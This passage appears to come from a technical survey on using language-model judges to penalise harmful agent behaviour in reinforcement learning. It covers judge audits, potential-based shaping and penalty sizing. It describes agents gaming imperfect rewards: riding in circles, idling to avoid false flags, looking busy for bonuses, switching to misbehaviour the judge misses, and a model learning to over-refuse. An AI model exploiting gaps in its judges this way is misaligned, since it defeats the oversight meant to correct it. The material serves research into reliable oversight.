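Nait El Barj and Sautory attribute the improvement to a penalty the reward model had learned for going to the upper right when the cheese was elsewhere. This is plausible, since GPT-4 judged the episodes with the cheese as the goal, and in more than half of them the mouse failed to reach it in time, probably often because it headed for the corner.

The results for different region sizes also fit this explanation. At size 1 the cheese is always in the same place, so even a perfect reward model could not teach the mouse the difference. In large regions the mouse learns to look for the cheese without help. This would explain why the method helped most at sizes in between.

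Nait El Barj and Sautory report no direct test of what the reward model had learned. They could have kept the maze and the path to the corner fixed, moved the cheese and recorded how the model's output changed. If the model had learned the penalty, its output should have dropped whenever the cheese was not in the corner. It might instead have learned to reward reaching the cheese regardless of the corner, or to reward some kinds of route more than others.

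In the last third of training, the cheese was still in the upper right, so the mouse had few chances to go to the corner while the cheese was far away. A penalty for doing so would rarely have applied, especially in small regions. Any large change in the reward might also have loosened the mouse's habit, and this too might have worked best at medium sizes. Testing that would require a reward model trained on shuffled preferences. Extra training does not explain the gains, because the second mouse trained for just as long, but with only one mouse of each kind, they could be due to chance.

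### Auditing a judge before training

An audit starts with people labelling the agent's episodes without seeing the judge's verdicts. At least two people should label some of the episodes, because labellers will not always agree. Wang and colleagues' labellers agreed on 88.4% of phone episodes, and Lù and colleagues' on 89.3% of the web episodes that two people labelled. The sample needs many examples of both good and bad behaviour, because small counts leave the judge's error rates uncertain. With six misses in 52, as with the improved rubric, the true miss rate could be anywhere between about 5% and 23%.

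The audit should report the catch rate and the false-flag rate separately, because overall accuracy can be misleading. Only ten of the 62 customer-service test episodes were successes, so a judge that marked every episode as a failure would have been 84% accurate, compared with 77% for the improved rubric.

Wang and colleagues also trained a phone agent with GRPO, using a different judge for the reward in each condition. The error rates below are derived from their figures. A flag means the judge called the episode a failure. The last column is the agent's best success rate on the easy tasks, averaged over three seeds.

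| Source of the reward | Catch rate | False-flag rate | Agent's success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based program | 99% | 13% | 54.6% |
| GPT-5 mini | 91% | 6% | 45.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 97% | 24% | 42.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 86% | 6% | 39.9% |

GPT-5.2 and Qwen were equally accurate overall, at 88.8%, but GPT-5.2 erred by rejecting successes and Qwen by rewarding failures. The agent trained with GPT-5.2 did slightly better, which suggests that rewarding failures does more harm. The evidence is weak, since the two agents tied on the full set of tasks at the end of training. The rule-based program had an advantage because it also graded the final test.

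A designer can have several judges vote, and trade misses against false flags by changing how many favourable votes an episode needs for approval. With GPT-5 mini asked in six ways, requiring three votes gives a catch rate of about 88% and a false-flag rate of 7%. Requiring five raises these to about 96% and 33%.

The frequency of the bad behaviour also matters. Lù and colleagues asked GPT-4o mini whether web agents had taken unnecessary actions that could have side effects. Given the page's text, it caught 70.8% of the cases, but only 7.2% of its flags were correct. It did about as well without the page's text or a screenshot, so it may have been guessing from the list of actions. The same model had done far better on cat deaths, so a judge needs a separate audit for each kind of harm.

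The next step is to change things that should not affect the verdict and count how many verdicts change. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends running every comparison in both orders and, if the preference flips, declaring a tie or asking a person. For single episodes, the designer can reword the question, since a small wording change strongly affected Whittingham's judge. The designer could also apply Tripathi and colleagues' method by rewriting an agent's messages to sound more confident, leaving its actions unchanged, and checking whether the judge becomes more lenient.

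Finally, the audit has to continue during training. Luu and colleagues regularly collected new episodes, had the judge rate them, retrained the reward model and recalculated the rewards of stored episodes. This keeps the reward model up to date with the agent, but checking whether the judge has become less reliable requires new human labels. The judge did become less reliable in Wong and colleagues' coding experiments.

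Even if both error rates stay the same, a larger share of the judge's flags will be wrong as the agent improves. At the start, only 12 of the cat judge's 6,064 unfavourable verdicts were false alarms. Whittingham's final robot killed the cat in 3.1% of episodes. With the same error rates, the judge would flag about 300 of the 310 deaths in 10,000 episodes, along with about 31 harmless episodes, so about one flag in eleven would be wrong. The new labels should therefore include many of the episodes the judge has flagged, as well as a random sample of the rest.

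## Feedback that speeds learning and feedback that changes the goal

The harm from a judge's mistakes depends on whether shaping is used for *guidance* or *correction*. Guidance helps the agent find behaviour that the task reward already favours, such as reaching the fruit. Correction, such as a penalty for killing the cat, has to outweigh the task reward.

Much of the work on language-model shaping aims to guide the agent. In *A Simple Framework for Intrinsic Reward-Shaping for RL using LLM Feedback*, Zhang, Parashar and Saha had GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 write code for extra rewards in the battle game Pokémon Showdown. Agents trained with these rewards won more than 80% of their games against an agent trained without them. But the method does not prevent the extra rewards from changing which strategy is best. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) warns that a one-time bonus for a milestone can change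 which route the agent prefers, and that a bonus on every step can make it delay finishing.

*Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) recounts the best-known case, a simulated bicycle from 1998. Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded the bicycle for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away. It learned to ride in circles around its starting point, because it earned reward on one half of each circle and lost nothing on the other.

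### Hints that cancel out

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a kind of shaping that avoids this. The designer gives each state *s* a number Φ(*s*), called its *potential*, which estimates how promising the state is. When the agent moves from *s* to *s′*, it receives the task reward plus

$$F = \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Riding towards the goal now earns a bonus, and riding away brings a penalty of about the same size. Adding *F* provably leaves the set of best policies unchanged, however bad the potentials are.

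To prove it, add up the extra rewards over an episode, discounting them as usual. For three steps, the sum is

$$\big[\gamma\Phi(s_1)-\Phi(s_0)\big]+\gamma\big[\gamma\Phi(s_2)-\Phi(s_1)\big]+\gamma^2\big[\gamma\Phi(s_3)-\Phi(s_2)\big]$$

The term γΦ(*s*₁) appears once with a plus and once with a minus, and so does γ²Φ(*s*₂). Only the first and last potentials remain. For an episode of *N* steps, the return *G* becomes

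$$G' = G + \gamma^N\Phi(s_N) - \Phi(s_0)$$

The agent can't influence Φ(*s*₀), because it has not acted yet. If the last potential also drops out, every policy's return from that starting state shifts by the same amount, so the policies keep their ranking and a nearly optimal policy remains nearly optimal.

Ng and colleagues also proved a partial converse. Bahrpeyma (2026) explains in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that no other form of added reward for moving between states is safe in every environment. A different bonus may still be harmless in a particular task, but showing this requires some knowledge of how the task works. The lecture notes *Reward Shaping* credit Porteus with a 1975 result similar to the main theorem.

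The theorem requires that the γ in *F* be the discount factor used in training and that the potential depend only on information in the state. In a task that never ends, the potentials must also be bounded, so that the last term shrinks to zero as *N* grows.

In a task that ends, the potential must be zero wherever an episode stops. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) shows why, using an agent that chooses between two final states. One gives no reward and has a potential of 1,000, while the other gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10. If γ is 0.9 and the agent starts from a state with zero potential, the shaped rewards are 900 and 109, so the agent picks the state with no reward. Setting both final potentials to zero restores the correct choice. The rule also applies when a time limit cuts an episode off, though the state where it stopped can keep its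 usual potential in episodes that continue past it.

The potential may change during training, for instance because the designer retrains the reward model. But the potential added when the agent enters a state must come from the same version as the potential subtracted at the next step. Otherwise the middle terms no longer cancel.

### Badly wrong scores in a three-state task

In *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback*, Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba (2026) apply the theorem to language models. Their model writes a plan of subgoals and scores the agent's progress on the current subgoal from 0 to 1. The potential is this score multiplied by a constant. They argue that the agent's best policy then stays the same however wrong the scores are.

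Hounwanou and colleagues check this on a task with three states, where γ is 0.9. Going forward takes the agent from *s*₀ to *s*₁ and then to *s*₂, where the episode ends with a reward of 1. The only other action gives a reward of −0.1 and puts the agent in *s*₀. They tried four sets of potentials, including one with values up to 20 times the final reward, and going forward twice was always best. The table shows the returns for one of their sets, in which every potential is 1, and for two others that test the theorem harder.

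| Behaviour from *s*₀ | Task reward only | Φ = 1, 1, 1 | Φ = 20, −20, 0 | Φ = 0, 0, −2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward twice | 0.90 | 0.71 | −19.10 | −0.72 |
| Forward and back, forever | −0.47 | −1.47 | −20.47 | −0.47 |
| Stay in *s*₀ forever | −1.00 | −2.00 | −21.00 | −1.00 |

Potentials of 20, −20 and 0 are badly wrong because they score the halfway point far below the start. The first step forward earns 0.9 × (−20) − 20 = −38, whereas staying put earns −2.1. But the second step forward earns 1 + 20 = 21, and the total of −38 + 0.9 × 21 = −19.1 is still the best available, because every return is exactly 20 lower than with the task reward alone. An agent that has rarely reached *s*₂ might take a long time to discover that moving forward is best, so wrong scores can make learning much slower.

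There is a problem in the column for Φ = 1. Hounwanou and colleagues write that the return shifts by −Φ(*s*₀) plus a final term that vanishes. The return would then be 0.9 − 1 = −0.1, but their own result is 0.71. The first step earns 0.9 − 1 = −0.1 and the second earns 1 + 0.9 − 1 = 0.9, which gives −0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.71. The difference of 0.81 is γ²Φ(*s*₂), the discounted potential of the final state. This term doesn't vanish because the episode ends after two steps, while their proof lets the number of steps go to infinity.

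The leftover term does no harm in that column, because it only adds to the return for finishing. With a potential of −2 at *s*₂ and zero elsewhere, the term makes going back and forth forever better than finishing. The scores in their system can't be negative, but a positive potential can also mislead an agent if there are several ways to finish, as Grześ's example shows. Setting Φ(*s*₂) to zero fixes both cases. With the other potentials at 1, the return is then −0.1, as predicted.

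### When the subgoal changes

A plan with several subgoals causes a more serious problem. Hounwanou and colleagues define the extra reward as γΦ(*s′*, *g*) − Φ(*s*, *g*), where *g* is the current subgoal. Suppose the agent completes *g* by reaching *s′* at step *t*, and the next subgoal is *g′*. The following step subtracts Φ(*s′*, *g′*) instead of Φ(*s′*, *g*), so the sum keeps the term

$$\gamma^{t}\big[\Phi(s',g)-\Phi(s',g')\big]$$

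The agent has just finished *g*, so its score for *g* should be close to 1. Its score for *g′* may be close to 0 because it has barely started on that subgoal. The agent therefore collects a bonus for completing *g*, whether or not *g* was useful. The published algorithm works this way, since it calculates the reward before checking whether to move to the next subgoal.

Shaping with subgoals can change which policies are best, contrary to their proposition that it leaves the best policies unchanged for any bounded potential and any rule that picks subgoals from the current state and subgoal. Suppose an agent is one step from an exit worth 1, but its plan begins with fetching a key it doesn't need. If γ is 0.9, leaving directly returns 1, and fetching the key first, which takes one extra step, returns 0.9. Now let the potential for fetching the key be 0 at the start and 1 at the key, and let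 all other potentials be zero. Leaving directly still returns 1, but the step to the key earns a shaping reward of 0.9, so the detour returns 0.9 + 0.9 = 1.8 and becomes the best policy.

Unnecessary subgoals are common. Hounwanou and colleagues used the language model Qwen-2.5 14B to plan 20 grid-world tasks, and its plans contained an average of 5.3 subgoals that matched nothing in the handwritten solutions.

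The repair is to evaluate the next potential at the new subgoal:

$$F = \gamma\Phi(s',g') - \Phi(s,g)$$

To do this, the algorithm checks for a new subgoal before calculating the reward. The step to the key then earns nothing extra, the detour returns 0.9 again, and leaving directly is best. The subgoal is now part of the state, so the ordinary theorem applies, provided the potential is still zero when the episode ends. Ng and colleagues handled subgoals this way in 1999. Their agent had to collect numbered flags in order, and the state recorded which flags it had collected.

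Hounwanou and colleagues could not have noticed the problem in their training runs because they had switched the shaping off. Scoring every step on an ordinary processor would have taken weeks. The agent also never completed a subgoal, because the wording of the plans did not match the phrases the program checked for.

### Why a potential cannot protect the cat

Suppose the quickest route to the fruit runs over the cat, so the task reward favours that route over the detour. Potential-based shaping changes the returns of both routes by the same amount, so running over the cat is still the best policy.

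Even a large drop in potential would not solve this, because the robot recovers the whole penalty by the time it reaches the fruit. Suppose the potential is −10 in every state after the cat has died and 0 in all others, including the final state, with γ at 0.99. The robot loses 9.9 when it crushes the cat, then gains 0.1 on each later step and 10 on the last one, when the potential returns to zero. After discounting, these amounts sum to zero. A designer could make the penalty permanent by keeping the final potential at −10 whenever the cat is dead, but that breaks the condition that protects the original goal.

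Fading the feedback out has the same limitation. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) describes a method that accepts any added reward and shrinks it during training until it no longer affects the best policy. Shrinking a penalty for killing the cat in this way would bring back the incentive to kill it.

A corrective penalty has to change the best policy, so the theorem can't protect it against wrong verdicts. Under the theorem, wrong guidance can waste a lot of training but leaves the best policy unchanged. If a corrective judge misses a cat's death, the robot keeps its reward for the quick route, and if the judge flags a harmless episode, the penalty discourages good behaviour. More training may then fit the policy more closely to the judge's mistakes, as happened when a language model learned to refuse questions about former capitals.

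Hounwanou and colleagues recommend that designers either use a potential or explain why they need something else. Preventing harm that the task reward encourages is a good reason not to use a potential, but only for the feedback about that harm. A designer could penalize the cat's death directly and use a potential for progress towards the fruit. The theorem then applies to the task reward and penalty together, so wrong progress scores could not change the best policy, although wrong verdicts about the cat still could.

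Potentials may still protect some cats in practice. If an equally short route avoids the cat, both routes earn the same task reward, and a low potential near the cat may lead the robot to choose the harmless one. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* proves that, for a simple agent that stores its estimates of future reward in a table, potential-based shaping leads to the same updates as starting with different estimates. Different starting estimates can affect which of two equally good routes the agent learns to take, but the designer can't rely on getting the harmless one.

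The theorem also doesn't describe an agent that is still learning. A low potential near the cat might keep the robot from discovering the shortcut for a long time, and a robot tested during that period would spare cats. With more training, it could still learn to run them over. So if a potential-based penalty seems to have removed bad behaviour that the task reward favours, the designer should train for longer before concluding that the behaviour is gone.

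### Noisy rankings and score differences

In *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning with Error-Prone Language Models*, Lin (2025) used the idea of a potential to cope with unreliable judges. An agent had to reach a green square in three grid worlds, and in the harder two it first had to fetch keys for one or two locked doors. Lin had a language model pick the state closer to the goal from each pair of consecutive states. A reward model trained on 2,500 to 6,000 of these pairs, depending on the task, learned to give each state a score σ(*s*). The agent's reward for moving from state *s* to *s′* was σ(*s′*) − σ(*s*), minus a constant penalty. Lin compared this with using the state's score itself as the reward.

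If the judge contradicts itself about a pair when asked repeatedly, training pulls the two scores together. Their difference is then close to zero, so the agent gets little reward in either direction when the judge is unsure. The four judges varied a lot in how often they ranked pairs correctly:

| Judge | No lock | One lock | Two locks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 100% | 98% | 99% |
| Llama-3 70B | 93% | 89% | 90% |
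| Mixtral | 76% | 65% | 60% |
| Llama-3 8B | 69% | 54% | 58% |

With GPT-4 or Llama-3 70B as the judge, and five seeds per condition, agents learned faster and reached higher final rewards when trained on score differences than on the scores themselves. With one answer per pair from Mixtral or Llama-3 8B, neither method worked in the grids with locks. On simulated robots, the scores themselves sometimes did better with these two judges. Lin suspects the prompt for a hopping robot, because its question about speed may have led the weaker judges to favour moving faster over simply moving forward.

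Lin then simulated judges that made random errors in the grid with two locks. When 60% of the answers were right, asking once per pair produced an average return of about zero over three seeds, but asking ten times brought it close to the best possible. This makes sense if the errors are independent, because right answers would then outnumber wrong ones for 63% of the pairs and be outnumbered for only 17%. Repetition can't fix a mistake that the judge makes every time. Still, with Mixtral as the judge, five queries per pair gave better results than one in all four tasks Lin tried, so at least some of its mistakes were inconsistent.

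However, Lin's method doesn't have the theorem's guarantee, because the formula leaves out γ and the score differences replace the task reward instead of adding to it. The scores help define the goal, so if they are consistently wrong, the agent can learn the wrong behaviour. Müller and Kudenko (2026), in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, also point out that the method can produce suboptimal policies.

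Müller and Kudenko kept the task reward and added potential-based shaping. Small vision-language models compared images of a simulated robot arm, and a reward model trained on their choices supplied the potential, which was set to zero at the end of each episode. The vision-language models chose correctly 48% to 75% of the time, depending on the task, while always choosing the image in the same position would be correct 49.5% of the time. In the five tasks where the models beat that baseline, shaping sped up learning compared with the task reward alone, over five runs each. Adding the reward model's scores directly to the task reward instead interfered with learning in three of those five tasks.

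Such gains are not guaranteed. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* found that a humanoid robot learned only marginally faster with potentials than with ordinary shaping, although the results with potentials were much less sensitive to the size of the added reward.

Müller and Kudenko also replaced the judge with a program whose accuracy they could set, and trained 20 agents at each accuracy level to open a door. Agents with mostly wrong feedback tended to learn more slowly at first than agents with none. But even agents whose feedback was always wrong learned the task and eventually did better than those without feedback. Müller and Kudenko suggest that the wrong feedback may have made the agents explore more.

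## Choosing the form and size of the penalty

A corrective penalty has to cost the agent more than the misbehaviour earns, but too large a penalty can stop the agent from doing the task at all. The simplest form subtracts a fixed amount *P* whenever the judge flags an episode:

$$R' = R - Pv$$

Here *R* is the task reward, and *v* is 1 if the judge flags the episode and 0 otherwise. This penalty works with any training algorithm, but someone has to choose *P*, and its usable range can be narrow. In *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017), a simulated robot with a penalty weight of 1 earned a lot of reward but broke its safety rule on a massive scale. With a weight of 5, it never learned to earn any reward.

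### How large a fixed penalty must be

Suppose misbehaviour earns a task reward of *R*, an acceptable attempt at the same task earns *b*, and the judge has a catch rate of *q*. Misbehaviour then earns *R* − *qP* on average. It stops paying when this falls below *b*, which happens when

$$P > \frac{R-b}{q}$$

With *R* = 1 and *b* = 0.1, *P* must exceed 1.0 if the judge detects 90% of the misbehaviour, and 1.8 if it detects half.

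False flags raise the minimum. With a false-flag rate of *f*, acceptable behaviour loses *fP* on average. With *f* = 0.3 and *P* = 1.8, it loses 0.54, so its average reward falls from 0.1 to −0.44. Misbehaviour with a catch rate of 0.5 still earns 1 − 0.9 = 0.1, so it pays better again. The penalty moves the two apart by only (*q* − *f*)*P*, and the condition becomes

$$P > \frac{R-b}{q-f}$$

In this example, *P* must exceed 4.5. If *q* equals *f*, the judge flags good and bad behaviour equally often, so no penalty helps. If *q* is smaller than *f*, the penalty encourages misbehaviour.

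Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derived a similar result for language models trained with GRPO when the verdict is the whole reward. If *p* is the probability of a bad answer, it changes at the rate

$$\dot p = -\eta\,\frac{q-f}{\sigma}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

where η sets the learning speed and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Bad answers die out if *q* is larger than *f* and take over if it is smaller, so a mediocre judge only slows learning down. Rad and colleagues saw the same reversal when they trained a small model to write Python with artificially corrupted verdicts. A penalty that competes with a task reward needs more than this, because (*q* − *f*)*P* also has to exceed *R* − *b*. The theory also treats the judge's mistakes as random.

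A designer who doesn't know *R* and *b* can use a worst-case bound. Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, consider tasks in which an unsafe state ends the episode. They replace the reward for entering one with a number just below

$$\min\Big(R_{\min},\ (R_{\min}-R_{\max})\frac{D}{C}\Big)$$

*R*min and *R*max are the smallest and largest rewards for a single step. *D* is the longest average time to end the episode among policies that always end it eventually. *C* measures how much the agent's choices, rather than chance, decide whether the episode ends safely, and it is 1 when nothing is random. With rewards between −0.1 and 1 per step, a *D* of 20 and a *C* of 1, the reward for an unsafe state must be below −22.

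In practice, their agent estimates the bound from the range of its critic's predictions. The bound has to work for any task reward within the range, so a particular task may need a much smaller penalty. They found that larger penalties slowed learning. The bound also holds only if the agent always receives the penalty, which is not the case if a judge misses some cases.

### When doing nothing pays best

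An agent that does nothing usually earns no task reward, but it may also never get flagged. It then earns 0, while an acceptable attempt earns *b* − *fP*. Doing nothing is better than an acceptable attempt once *P* exceeds *b*/*f*, so a useful penalty must lie between two limits:

$$\frac{R-b}{q-f} < P < \frac{b}{f}$$

The table gives both limits for *R* = 1 and *b* = 0.1.

| Catch rate | False-flag rate | *P* must exceed | *P* must stay below |
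|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0 | 1.0 | no limit |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1.8 | no limit |
| 0.9 | 0.05 | 1.06 | 2.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 4.5 | 0.33 |

No fixed penalty works in the last row. In general, a fixed penalty can work only if *f*/*q* is smaller than *b*/*R*, so when acceptable behaviour earns a tenth of what misbehaviour earns, the false-flag rate must be less than a tenth of the catch rate. Choosing a penalty was much easier in Whittingham's cat game. Killing the cat earned 0.892 in the corridor example and the detour earned 0.82, so any penalty from about 0.08 to 250 would have worked with that judge's error rates.

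Accidents can also make inaction the best policy, even with a perfect judge. Suppose a successful trip earns a car 1, a crash costs it *P* and staying parked earns 0. If the car crashes on a share *h* of its trips, driving pays only when

$$(1-h) - hP > 0, \quad\text{or}\quad h < \frac{1}{1+P}$$

With *P* = 10, a car that crashes on 5% of trips should drive, while a beginner that crashes on half of them should stay parked. But a parked car gets no practice, so it may never become good enough to drive. A penalty applied at every step can instead teach the agent to end the episode as soon as possible, by whatever means.

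Many designers have made collision penalties much too small, though one argument for small penalties is that large ones may teach a car not to move. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) examined nine published reward functions for self-driving cars. Seven gave a higher total to a car that crashed halfway to its destination than to one that stayed parked. None of the nine required safer driving than the paper estimated for a legally drunk American aged 16 or 17, although one was for a racing game, where crashes matter less. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small collision penalty and increasing it to its proper value as the car improves.

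The designer can also reward harmless effort by adding a bonus *e* for each attempt that the judge approves. Acceptable attempts then gain (1 − *f*)*e* on average, and misbehaviour gains (1 − *q*)*e*. In the last row of the table, with *P* = 4.5 and *e* = 2, an acceptable attempt earns 0.15, misbehaviour earns −0.25 and doing nothing earns 0. The bonus therefore works in a case that looked hopeless, but the agent now earns far more for trying than for succeeding, and may learn only to appear active. The bonus must also exclude idle agents, which Whittingham's reward for harmless failure did not do.

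### Cancelling the reward or mixing in another

Whittingham avoided choosing a *P* by cancelling the reward of every flagged episode. In general, this form is

$$R' = (1-v)R$$

When a flag cancels the reward, an acceptable attempt never earns less than zero, so false flags can't make it worse than doing nothing. The penalty also grows with whatever the misbehaviour would have earned, but the designer can't increase it beyond that. Misbehaviour still earns (1 − *q*)*R* on average, against (1 − *f*)*b* for acceptable behaviour. With *R* = 1, *b* = 0.1 and no false flags, the judge has to catch more than 90% of the misbehaviour for acceptable behaviour to earn more. In the corridor example, killing the cat earned about 0.03 after cancellation, so the method had plenty of room for error.

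Mixing suits judges that give scores or preferences rather than flags. The reward becomes λ*r̂* + (1 − λ)*R*, as in the maze with the cheese, where *r̂* comes from the reward model. If *r̂* scores the acceptable behaviour higher by an amount *D*, the judge's view prevails when

$$\lambda > \frac{R-b}{R-b+D}$$

For *R* − *b* = 0.9 and *D* = 1, λ must exceed 0.47. But *D* depends on the scale of the reward model, so the same λ can have a different effect after retraining. Raising λ also reduces the weight on the task. A reward model trained only on comparisons has no natural zero, and if its scores are negative at every step, the agent may learn to end episodes early.

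### Letting a cost limit set the penalty

Choosing penalty sizes by hand gets harder when there are several rules. In *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to reach a goal while looking at a marker 90% of the time and staying out of lava 99% of the time. They tried seven penalty sizes for each rule, from a tenth to ten times the scale of the main reward. Only two of the 49 combinations produced an agent that kept both rules and did the task well. When they added a third rule, about not running out of energy, none of the 343 combinations succeeded.

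They instead let the designer state how often each behaviour may occur, and let the algorithm find the penalty. With *J*R for the agent's average task reward, *J*C for the share of flagged behaviour and *d* for the limit, the problem is to maximise *J*R while keeping *J*C at or below *d*. The usual method combines the two:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{P\ge 0}\ J_R - P\,(J_C-d)$$

Here π is the policy, and the penalty *P* is now a *Lagrange multiplier*, which changes during training:

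$$P \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ P+\eta\,(J_C-d)\big)$$

If the limit is 1%, the judge flags 5% of episodes and η is 10, *P* rises by 0.4. When the flag rate is below the limit, *P* falls. In the simple example, *P* would ideally settle at (*R* − *b*)/(*q* − *f*), the size at which misbehaviour and acceptable behaviour earn equal reward. This adjusts *P* toward the minimum penalty without anyone having to measure *R* or *b*. The best policy may still misbehave occasionally, up to the limit.

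A multiplier can also adapt as the agent improves. If the agent finds a kind of misbehaviour that earns more reward, a fixed penalty may become too small, whereas the multiplier rises as long as the judge catches enough of the new cases. In *Power-Budgeted Underwater Vehicle Control via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the multiplier adjusts to a suitable penalty on energy use for each vehicle and task. That penalty is based on direct measurements of power, which are much easier to trust than a judge's opinion.

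But the multiplier keeps rising while the agent is over the limit, so the penalty may be much too large by the time the agent has changed its behaviour. According to *Model-based Chance-Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Separated Proportional-Integral Lagrangian* (2021), such overshooting and oscillation often lead to poor policies and unstable learning. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (2020) adjusts the penalty using the current violation and its trend as well as the accumulated violation.

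A limit alone doesn't rule out inaction either, since an idle agent easily stays under it. To keep training stable, Roy and colleagues had capped the total weight on all the rules and the task, so rising penalties left almost no weight for the task. They therefore added a minimum success rate with its own multiplier. *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that this multiplier can weight the ordinary task reward, so the agent gets frequent hints instead of a rare signal for finishing. *Value constrained model-free continuous control* (2019) instead minimises the cost while requiring a minimum task reward. However, either minimum pushes the agent towards misbehaviour if harmless behaviour can't reach it.

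*Position* (2025) argues for limits whenever a requirement is non-negotiable, because a fixed penalty lets the agent violate the requirement in exchange for enough reward. It concedes that fixed penalties are simple and often adequate, and that training with limits can oscillate or diverge. With limits, the designer also still has to choose η and the limit itself.

### Limits and fixed penalties with a biased judge

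A cost limit restricts what the judge flags, which may differ from what the agent does. If a share *m* of episodes contain misbehaviour, the judge flags *mq* + (1 − *m*)*f* of all episodes. The largest share of misbehaviour that stays within the limit is therefore

$$m = \frac{d-f}{q-f}$$

With no false flags and a catch rate of 0.5, a 1% limit on flagged episodes allows misbehaviour in 2% of episodes. With a false-flag rate of 5%, even a perfectly behaved agent breaks the limit. The multiplier then keeps rising until the agent finds behaviour the judge doesn't flag, which may be doing nothing. A fixed penalty of 1.5 would reduce the same agent's reward by an average of 0.075 per episode, and the reduction would not grow.

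The designer can allow for false flags by setting the limit on the flag rate to *d* = *f* + *m*(*q* − *f*), where *f* is the false-flag rate, *m* is the rate of misbehaviour to be allowed, and *q* is the share of misbehaviour that is flagged. To allow 1% misbehaviour with *q* = 0.9 and *f* = 0.05, the limit should be 5.85%. If the false-flag rate later drops to 4%, the same limit allows about 2.2% misbehaviour, so the designer has to keep measuring the false-flag rate.

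Neither method deters misbehaviour that the judge never flags. A multiplier can make this worse, because the flag rate falls as the agent switches to unflagged misbehaviour, which lowers the penalty for the misbehaviour that the judge does flag. Short bursts of errors by the judge are also a problem. In *Seeing Before Colliding*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) found that a vision-language model's unfiltered errors could inflate the multiplier in a driving task.

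GRPO creates another difficulty for both methods, because it divides rewards by their standard deviation within each group of answers. Suppose two of four answers are correct and get a reward of 1, the other two get 0, and the judge flags one of the correct answers. Without a penalty, the correct answers have an advantage of 1 and the wrong ones −1. With a penalty of 10, the rewards are 1, −9, 0 and 0, and the advantages are about 0.74, −1.72, 0.49 and 0.49. Raising the penalty to 100 barely changes the flagged answer's advantage, but it cuts the gap between the unflagged correct answer and the wrong ones from 0.25 to 0.02, so the model learns almost nothing about correctness from this group.

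*Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen et al., 2026) recommends standardising the task reward and the cost separately, then combining them with the chosen weights. Across a grid world, a driving benchmark and a mathematics task, this kept agents closer to their limits while maintaining or improving task performance. However, standardising the cost can amplify rare false flags. If the judge flags only one answer in a group of 16, that answer gets a standardised cost of 3.9, even if the judge is wrong.

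### An artificial conscience

Instead of changing the reward, a designer can lower the scores of actions just before the agent chooses between them. Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2021), in *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?*, called this an artificial conscience and tested it on 25 text adventure games. Their agent estimates the future reward *Q(s,a)* of each possible action. The conscience changes the estimate to

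$$Q'(s,a) = Q(s,a) - B\cdot\mathbf 1[m(a)>\tau]$$

Here *m(a)* is a language model's score for how immoral the action is, and the bracket equals 1 when the score exceeds the threshold τ and 0 otherwise. Hendrycks and colleagues set *B* to 10, which effectively banned flagged actions. They compared this with subtracting 0.5 from the reward for each flagged action, then tested both penalties again with a perfect judge that used the games' own moral labels. The harm score below is the total severity of the immoral actions in an episode.

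| Method | Judge | Harm score | Game completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 3.13 | 3.68% |
| Reward penalty | Language model | 2.15 | 3.68% |
| Conscience | Language model | 1.90 | 3.64% |
| Reward penalty | Perfect | 1.26 | 3.64% |
| Conscience | Perfect | 0.13 | 3.52% |

The conscience did better with both judges, but the penalty of 0.5 may have been too small, since some harmful actions earned points. The agents also completed less than 4% of the games, so the results provide little evidence about harm that an agent must do to progress. Using the language model's raw score instead of a threshold raised the harm score to 2.42 and reduced completion to 3.08%, probably because small errors then affected every action.

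A conscience works from the start of training, so the agent doesn't have to commit many murders before it learns to avoid murder. But the judge has to assess an action before seeing its consequences, and here it was given only the action. It also has to run at every decision, and one false flag can block a step that the task requires. If it flags every available action, all the scores fall by 10 and the agent's choice stays the same. Because the agent still learns its estimates from the task reward, removing the conscience would probably bring back much of the harm.

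Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, applied a similar idea only after training. They mixed the agent's action probabilities with probabilities derived from a judge:

$$\pi(a) = (1-\alpha)P_{\text{agent}}(a) + \alpha P_{\text{judge}}(a)$$

In ten text games, the original agent earned 29.7% of the available points and committed 62% more ethical violations than an agent choosing at random. With α at 0.5, violations fell to the random agent's level, but points fell to 15.6%, not far above the random agent's 12.0%. An agent trained with a conscience seems to offer a better trade-off, since it earned 27.7% of the points with only 6% more violations than random. Mixing, however, allows α to be changed without retraining and can target a particular kind of harm. With α at 1 and the judge focused on killing, killings fell to half the random agent's level.

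The judges in this experiment caught about 90% of the violations but raised many false alarms. For killing, the reported figures imply that only about one flag in nine was correct. Mujtaba and colleagues accept this because false alarms mostly make the agent more cautious, but the false alarms probably also contributed to the lost points.

### Setting the size from a labelled sample

The first step is to audit the judge and estimate *q* and *f*. Suppose the judge flags 90 of 100 bad episodes and 4 of 200 acceptable ones. The estimates are then *q* = 0.90 and *f* = 0.02, but with samples this small, *q* could be as low as 0.83 and *f* as high as 0.05. The calculation should use these pessimistic values.

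Next, the designer estimates *R* and *b* by comparing good and bad behaviour from the same starting positions. A plain average over the sample could mislead, because misbehaviour may be more common on easy or difficult tasks. *R* should be the most that misbehaviour could plausibly earn, since training will favour whichever form earns the most.

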